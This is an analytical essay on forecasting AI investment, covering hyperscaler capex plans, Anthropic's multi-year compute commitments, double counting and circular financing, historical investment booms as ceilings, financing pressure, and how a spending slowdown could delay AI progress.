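Together, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $110 billion to $120 billion more than analysts expected. The percentages use the middle of Alphabet's range. The Bloomberg figures come from its articles *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) and *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026). The figures from LSEG, a financial data company, come from IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026) and Capital Brief's *Amazon shares plunge after showing USD200b capex plan for 2026*.

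Chalfin and Pugh (2026) write in *Raising Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* that their capex forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were well above the consensus, but that all three companies still exceeded them. Their estimate for the five largest hyperscalers rose from $600 billion in November 2025 to $620 billion in January and $750 billion in February, so most of the increase came after the companies had announced their plans.

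In October 2025, more than three months before it gave a figure, Alphabet said it planned a "significant increase" in spending, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In February analysts still expected an increase of only about 30 per cent, but Alphabet planned to spend roughly double what it had spent in 2025.

A forecaster who ignored every hint and extended the recent trend would have done better than the analysts. Chalfin and Pugh calculate that the five companies' spending had grown by more than 60 per cent in each of the previous two years, and their new estimate implied growth of 67 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that hyperscaler capex had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with its earlier projection. The February announcements surprised anyone who expected growth to slow, but they should hardly have changed a forecast that already assumed 60 per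 cent growth.

Guidance issued in February covers companies' spending over the following eleven months, so it gives about half a year's warning on average. It also proved somewhat low. Fitzgerald records that by October Amazon had raised its plan to $220 billion and Alphabet had raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion, increases of 10 and 11 per cent. To reach even the bottom of their ranges, Alphabet would have to spend 23 per cent more in the fourth quarter than in the third, and Meta 41 per cent more, so part of the planned spending could still slip into 2027.

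Alphabet expects its 2027 capex to "increase significantly", and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" that year. Alphabet used almost the same words before doubling its budget, but one precedent is not enough to derive a numerical forecast from such wording.

### Anthropic's $900 billion

Contracts can reach much further ahead than a yearly plan. Anthropic's filings for its share sale disclosed several totals for its future spending, mostly on computing:

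| Published in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Spending with six partners over a decade |
| 26 October | Up to $567 billion | Planned spending on computing |
| 26 October | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

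The totals come, in order, from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries a Reuters report on a confidential draft; Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026); Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026); Rijo; and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

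The draft that Reuters saw listed minimum payments of $252.5 billion from Anthropic to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts them at $276.2 billion in the November filing, an increase of 9 per cent. These figures are easier to compare than those in the headlines, which showed Anthropic's commitments rising by 74 per cent in six weeks. Much of that rise probably came from counting different things.

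The payments also run until 2045, but about half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first twelve months, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Spread evenly until 2045, the full amount would be about $47 billion a year, not much more than the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was already spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

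These commitments could understate what Anthropic expects to spend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company had to arrange computing years before it knew how much revenue it would bring in. He said the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. Amodei had an interest in sounding prudent, but Anthropic's later purchases are consistent with his account. The short-term computing it rented in the third quarter of 2026 cost significantly more than comparable computing under its long contracts, so the company had evidently committed to less than it later wanted.

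Revenue growth probably came before some of the largest commitments. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue had grown ninefold in a year, to an annual rate of $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. The following April, Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years and arranged for chip capacity from Google and Broadcom to arrive from 2027, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. This sequence suggests that revenue growth can signal new contracts several months ahead and new computing capacity more than a year ahead. But this is only one company, and it could not have earned that revenue without computing capacity it had arranged earlier.

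A company's revenue can also disappear faster than its spending commitments. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to 15 per cent of the computing and other bills due in the year from October.

### Why announcements exaggerate

Several companies can announce the same spending. Suppose an AI developer agrees to rent $100 million of computing from a cloud company. The cloud company orders $60 million of chips to provide it, and the chip designer orders $20 million of memory. The three announcements add up to $180 million, but the developer is paying only $100 million, which has to cover the chips and the memory.

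The same thing happens on a much larger scale with Anthropic's commitments. The $276.2 billion that it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft also appears in those companies' backlogs of future sales. Google reported $924 billion of its own future purchase commitments in October, according to Fitzgerald, and some of those purchases presumably supply the computing it has promised Anthropic. Adding Google's total to Anthropic's would count those purchases twice.

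Some commitments also allow the buyer to withdraw. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, or 24 per cent, depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet or comes with a right to terminate. Suppliers may still need to find sites, loans or regulatory approval. But the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under agreements without a fixed price, so actual spending could be higher or lower than the total.

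Under its deal with SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total, but PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) notes that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice immediately, it would owe about $3.75 billion more, a twelfth of the $45 billion.

Suppliers sometimes finance their own customers, which is known as circular financing. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested, with $20 billion of the new money dependent on milestones. Together these investments could cover up to a third of the $100 billion Anthropic promised to spend on Amazon's cloud. The chipmaker AMD likewise committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares while supplying it with computing worth more than $20 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic,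 Adding It Up* describes a further credit line from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing and expires 30 months after Anthropic's shares begin trading.

If Amazon builds the data centres, the computing capacity exists even if the financing is circular. But a supplier's investment in a customer is weaker evidence of demand than a customer's payment, and the customer may have to cut its orders if the supplier stops investing.

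### Chips, power and building sites

Component orders can reveal spending before it appears in the cloud companies' accounts. Orders for the scarcest components are the most useful. According to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, limited AI chip production in 2025. New capacity in either would have allowed more AI chips, while extra capacity for the processors themselves would have made little difference.

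Construction of chip factories gives the earliest warning. A new factory takes roughly two years to reach production, so today's construction limits how quickly supply can grow in 2028 but barely affects 2027. Shipments are a much later signal. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is good evidence that buyers were spending more, but it came after the increase had begun. Memory orders are harder to interpret because their value can rise when prices do, as happened in 2026.

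Bond issues usually come after a decision to build. Chalfin and Pugh had forecast about $93 billion of hyperscaler bonds for 2026, and they used capex to predict borrowing, so after the February announcements they thought the total might be higher. Some private loans fund more specific purchases. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a proposed deal of roughly $36 billion to buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments would repay the lenders, so adding the loan to Anthropic's commitments would count the same money twice.

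Contracts for clean power do not by themselves indicate a surge in AI, because companies buy clean power to meet climate targets as well as to run new machines. BNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* reports that the largest data-centre operators signed about half of all corporate clean-power contracts in 2025. Their share had been higher only in 2021, when Microsoft and Amazon greatly increased their purchases. That earlier peak was a misleading signal, since AI chip sales did not jump until two years later.

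Orders for gas turbines and requests to connect to the grid could give years of notice, because both can involve long waits. But a developer can request connections at several possible sites and build on only one, so a longer queue may reflect more speculation as well as more construction. A turbine order with a large deposit is better evidence, though the customer may have nothing to do with AI. Satellite images can show whether builders have cleared the land and installed cooling equipment, but not how many chips are inside, and by the time a building appears, its owner has usually been committed for months. There seems to be no published comparison of these three signals with later spending.

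An accurate forecast of total AI spending may still fail to predict the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to users other than the five leading developers. If capital spending doubles because cloud companies are buying chips for those other users, training runs may not grow at all.

### Promises and appropriations

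Government announcements need the same scrutiny. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The recommendation showed that some people with access to legislators wanted a surge, but it provided no money. Calls for new Manhattan Projects were already common enough in 2013 that Wellerstein argued against the idea, so another call is weak evidence that a surge is coming.

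In the United States, Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and appropriates the money in another. For example, it never appropriated enough money for the programme in the 1980 fusion law. Kennedy's May 1961 speech was a much better signal because Congress quickly voted extra money for NASA. A forecaster who waited for that vote would still have had about three years' warning of the peak in fiscal 1965.

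President Trump announced Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, at the White House in January 2025, but the companies involved expected to share the cost between them, without government funding. They planned to invest $100 billion initially and aimed to reach $500 billion by 2029. Futurum Group reports that by September 2025 they had planned about 7 gigawatts of capacity at five sites and more than $400 billion of commitments within the first three years. These plans belong in a forecast of company spending, and including them in government spending as well would count them twice.

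Voluntary accords between governments and AI companies are even less closely tied to spending. A company that promises to test its models or share information may have to hire more staff, but it has not committed to building a data centre. An accord may show that political leaders' motives are changing and that they have begun to care about AI. It becomes evidence of mobilisation only if a legislature appropriates money or an agency signs a contract.

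### Updating a forecast

For signals without an amount, such as a rival's success or a run of missing papers, a forecaster can adjust the probability of a surge. Suppose that the chance of one next year is 10 per cent, and that a signal appears before 60 per cent of surges and in 20 per cent of years without one. Once it appears, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

If the signal appeared in only 5 per cent of years without a surge, the chance of a surge when it appeared would be 57 per cent. That chance depends heavily on the rate of false alarms, which is a guess for most of these signals.

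When a signal does come with an amount, a forecaster can follow a short procedure:

1. Write down the forecast from before the signal. A continuation of recent growth is a reasonable start.
2. Find out who has to pay, when, and whether they can still withdraw. Keep only what is due in the forecast period.
3. Count each dollar once, at one point between the AI developer and the chip factory.
4. Compare the result with the original forecast. If the forecast already included that much, raise its lower end and leave the middle alone.
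5. Adjust for expected prices to get computing, then estimate how much of that computing will go to training.

Anthropic's filing gives a rough example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the company's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year. If that growth continued from a rate of $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $100 billion over the next twelve months. The filing shows $70.7 billion in contract payments due in that period, of which about $66 billion is unconditional. A forecaster who expected the trend to continue should keep the $100 billion estimate but be more confident that spending will not fall far below $66 billion. One who expected spending to stay at $40 billion a year should raise the forecast to at least $66 billion.

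## How large an AI surge can become and how it could end

In both 2025 and 2026, a forecaster who extended the recent growth of AI spending would have beaten the analysts who expected it to slow. British railway investors once relied too heavily on a similar lesson. Share prices fell after a boom in the mid-1830s, but projects begun during it later succeeded, and people concluded that the boom had ended too soon. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, traces the Railway Mania of the 1840s to that experience. The second boom was about twice as large, and most of its investors lost heavily.

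### Investment as a share of the economy

Spending on a technology can't keep doubling as a share of a country's GDP, so the peaks for earlier technologies give a rough idea of how much further AI spending could rise. Each figure in the table is one country's spending on building a technology in one year, as a share of its GDP.

| Technology | Peak | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain | 1847 | 7.3% |
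| Railways, United States | Early 1870s | Nearly 5% |
| Telecoms, United States | 2000 | 1.2% |
| Manhattan Project | 1940s | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1966 | 0.4% |
| AI, United States | 2026, still rising | 1.8% |

Odlyzko gives the British figure, and the historian Ahamed (2026) gives the American railway figure in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. The telecoms peak comes from Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*. The figures for the two government programmes come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* and include research and operations as well as construction.

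The AI figure is Goldman Sachs's estimate that companies will invest $581 billion in the United States in 2026. In December 2025, the bank had put AI capex at only 0.8 per cent of GDP, but some of the increase may come from a broader definition. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports a similar estimate of about 2 per cent from the research firm TS Lombard. Slok's figures are higher, at 1.4 per cent for 2025 and 3.1 per cent for 2027, because he counts everything the hyperscalers buy, including equipment for other countries.

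Estimates of the telecoms boom vary even more. Ahamed counts all investment in information technology, which reached nearly 5 per cent of GDP. In December Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion, or about 2.2 per cent of GDP, in 2026 to match the telecoms peak. Analysts now expect them to spend more, so AI investment is passing the telecoms peak on Goldman Sachs's measure and Slok's, but not on Ahamed's.

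The number of doublings left before investment reaches a ceiling is log₂(ceiling ÷ present share). Going from 1.8 per cent to a ceiling of 5 per cent takes about one and a half doublings. The last column assumes that investment grows by 60 per cent a year, as TrendForce expects for capex in 2027, and that nominal GDP grows by 5 per cent a year.

| Ceiling | Yearly investment at 2026 GDP | Doublings left | First year above it |
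|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, the average for American railways in the 1870s and 1880s | $0.8 trillion | 0.5 | 2027 |
| 5% | $1.6 trillion | 1.5 | 2029 |
| 7.3%, the British railway peak | $2.4 trillion | 2.0 | 2030 |

If investment doubled every year, it would pass 5 per cent in 2028. Investment can double only twice more without exceeding the largest boom in the table, so it cannot keep growing at its 2026 rate until the end of the decade unless the AI boom becomes larger than every earlier boom listed there.

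A country can spend more than 5 per cent of its output on one goal if it wants to badly enough. The British government spent £107 million in 1814, during the war with Napoleon, when GDP was about £300 million. Supporters of the Railway Mania used this to argue that Britain could afford the railways. It could, but they were wrong about how profitable the railways would be.

### What this means for a 1 per cent cap

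Total AI investment has passed 1 per cent of GDP, but Cotra's cap of 1 per cent applies to the cost of a single training run. The most expensive known run, for Grok 4, cost about $490 million, less than a thousandth of this year's American AI investment. The cost of the largest run could double nine times before reaching the cap.

But total investment would probably reach its own ceiling first. Suppose it rises to 5 per cent of GDP, the largest developer controls a fifth of it, and that developer puts a tenth of its share into one run. (OpenAI put about a tenth of its research computing into final runs in 2024.) The run would cost 0.1 per cent of GDP, or $32 billion, a tenth of what Cotra's cap allows. In the earlier calculation with all her growth rates corrected, this lower cap would delay the goal by only about a year, from 2031 to 2032, because better algorithms would provide much of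 the remaining progress.

Cotra based her spending cap on the peaks of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Companies that expect a profit have now spent well beyond those peaks, so the two projects are a poor guide to how much an industry will spend.

### Chips, memory and power

Memory is still scarce. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM and most of its high-bandwidth memory (Soto, Thieu and Allen, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, 2026). Developers also have to wait for grid connections, permits, specialised workers and equipment such as transformers. So far these shortages have not stopped the biggest sites from growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

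Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, argue that such bottlenecks usually delay construction without reducing the total amount built. But if enough projects stall at once, for example because of a transformer shortage, investors may doubt that revenue will arrive in time to justify the cost and may cut their planned spending.

The cause of a slowdown would be hard to identify from spending alone. Soto and colleagues note that companies might have built enough, expected lower returns or found it harder to borrow. They suggest watching for capital spending that keeps rising while the number of new construction projects levels off, which might be an early sign of supply constraints.

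### Paying for it

In December 2025 Goldman Sachs thought supply shortages or investors' willingness to fund them would limit the hyperscalers' spending before their cash flow did. The hyperscalers have since used up most of their spare cash. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers' capex was growing by about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by 23 per cent. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

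On those trends, Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) in the third quarter of 2026, although a fine and spending to build up chip inventory contributed to Alphabet's. Over the previous twelve months, those three companies and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

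The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the five largest hyperscalers issued $136 billion of debt in 2025, equal to about a third of their capex, and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. Chalfin and Pugh had forecast about $93 billion of hyperscaler bonds for the whole year, so forecasters underestimated the borrowing as well as the spending. Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

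All five companies are still profitable despite borrowing more, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over several years. The borrowing does not mean they are about to run out of money, but they now depend on lenders and shareholders who could change their minds. Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery before 2029.

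### A plateau at just over $1 trillion

Analysts expect hyperscaler capex to level off after 2027. The consensus forecast charted by Vanguard, an investment company, rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

According to Vanguard, capex grew by 56 per cent in 2024, 73 per cent in 2025 and 87 per cent in 2026. The consensus forecast is for growth to fall to about 42 per cent in 2027 and almost nothing after that. The starting point for these forecasts has kept rising, which looks much like the IEA's solar forecasts, where the starting point rose each year but little further growth was assumed.

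The analysts have better reasons for expecting a limit this time. Murugaboopathy and Dogra, in *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, calculate that between 2025 and 2027 the five hyperscalers' yearly capex will rise by $1.57 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow. Much faster growth would also soon take AI beyond its historical precedents. A June article on Advisor Perspectives cites a technology chief executive who thinks spending could reach $4 trillion in 2030. Understanding AI estimates that 70 to 75 per cent of big technology companies' capex goes to the United States. If the $4 trillion is a worldwide total and the same share goes to the United States, AI would take 7 to 8 per cent of American GDP, making it about as large relative to the economy as the Railway Mania at its peak.

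Lee and Greenbaum's scenario falls between the two. In it, AI capital spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16 per cent a year. They present it as a way to test assumptions, not a forecast. If chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than expected, companies will have to spend more just to maintain the computing capacity they have.

### The case for a bust

The earlier booms give little support for a plateau, because most ended in a sharp fall. British railway investment dropped by 78 per cent between 1847 and 1852. American housing investment, which Slok uses as another comparison, fell from 6.2 per cent of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0 per cent by the end of 2008. The Manhattan Project and Apollo also shrank quickly, although both had achieved their goals. A consensus forecast of flat investment may be the average of forecasts from analysts who expect further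 growth and others who expect a fall.

Ahamed thinks AI could repeat the American railway crash of 1873. Railway companies had raised more than three-quarters of their money by selling bonds, and many had built lines with too few customers. The Franco-Prussian War had also made European investors less willing to lend. The banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for one railway but raised only $14 million, so he began lending the railway his depositors' money. His bank failed that September. Within two years, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and new construction had almost ceased.

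AI companies still rely much less on debt than those railways did. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the AI boom has not yet developed the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile, but identifies the shift from cash to debt as the main risk. Goldman Sachs found in August that its leading indicators of AI capex were near their highest levels since 2022. A crash in the next few months therefore looks unlikely, but those indicators are of little use for predicting 2028.

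Construction can continue for some time after a financial bust. The British Parliament approved a record 4,538 miles of railway in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850. Yet investment in 1850 was still as high as in 1845, because companies preferred to finish lines they had already paid for. The length of railway in service grew from 3,945 miles in 1847 to 7,336 in 1852. Data centres could also keep opening for a year or two after investors lost confidence. Railway track lasts for decades, but Lee and Greenbaum estimate that an AI chip lasts four to six years, so a long bust would eventually reduce the computing power available.

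### What a national project could add

A government could keep spending after private investors stopped, or bring companies' computing together. Epoch AI's estimate that a national project could put 2 × 10^29 operations into one training run by the end of 2027 assumed spending equal to NASA's peak share of GDP, 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion a year for three years. The calculation is:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

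The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware, and the term in brackets accounts for a dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing each year. An H100 chip performs 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar of its price, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations. A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gave 3 × 10^29. The headline figure falls between the two estimates and is about two years ahead of the trend.

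The run would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI thought the government could supply this by giving the project first claim on power from gas plants already due to open in 2027. It was less confident about chips, because a war over Taiwan might give the government a reason to start the project and also cut off the chip supply. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before a very large one.

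Companies' yearly investment in the United States is now more than twice the project's yearly budget, so matching NASA's peak would no longer be a surge. Most of the benefit would come from combining computing that several companies now use separately. Epoch AI estimated that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing and bring progress forward by about a year. A project that began now would not have three years to buy chips before the end of 2027, so to meet that date it would have to take over machines companies already own.

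### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Suppose again that effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold to reach some goal. Spending on the largest runs has recently grown 3.5-fold a year, chip price-performance 1.49-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If spending stops growing, the computing in each run still grows 1.49-fold a year because chips improve. Algorithms may also improve more slowly, since researchers would have less new computing for experiments. The second row assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the growth in computing, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, to about 1.3-fold a year.

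| Algorithmic progress | Spending keeps growing | Growth stops after two years | Growth stops now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at threefold a year | 3.3 years | 4.5 years | 6.2 years |
| Slows in proportion to computing | 3.3 years | 7.6 years | 13.9 years |

An immediate halt would delay the goal by 3 to 11 years, and a halt two years from now would delay it by 1 to 4. If spending on the largest run instead fell by 78 per cent now and then stayed flat, roughly as British railway investment did, the goal would come one to two years later than with an immediate halt.

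A plateau in total capex would probably cause less delay than the table shows, because the largest run takes such a small share of the total that a developer could keep enlarging the run. The hyperscalers would also keep adding equipment. On the consensus path, their capex over the previous five years would total about $1.7 trillion at the end of 2026 and $5.4 trillion at the end of 2030, even though yearly spending would hardly grow after 2027. In a bust, developers might no longer be able to afford so much equipment, but those that still had cash could probably rent chips cheaply, which would offset part of the delay.
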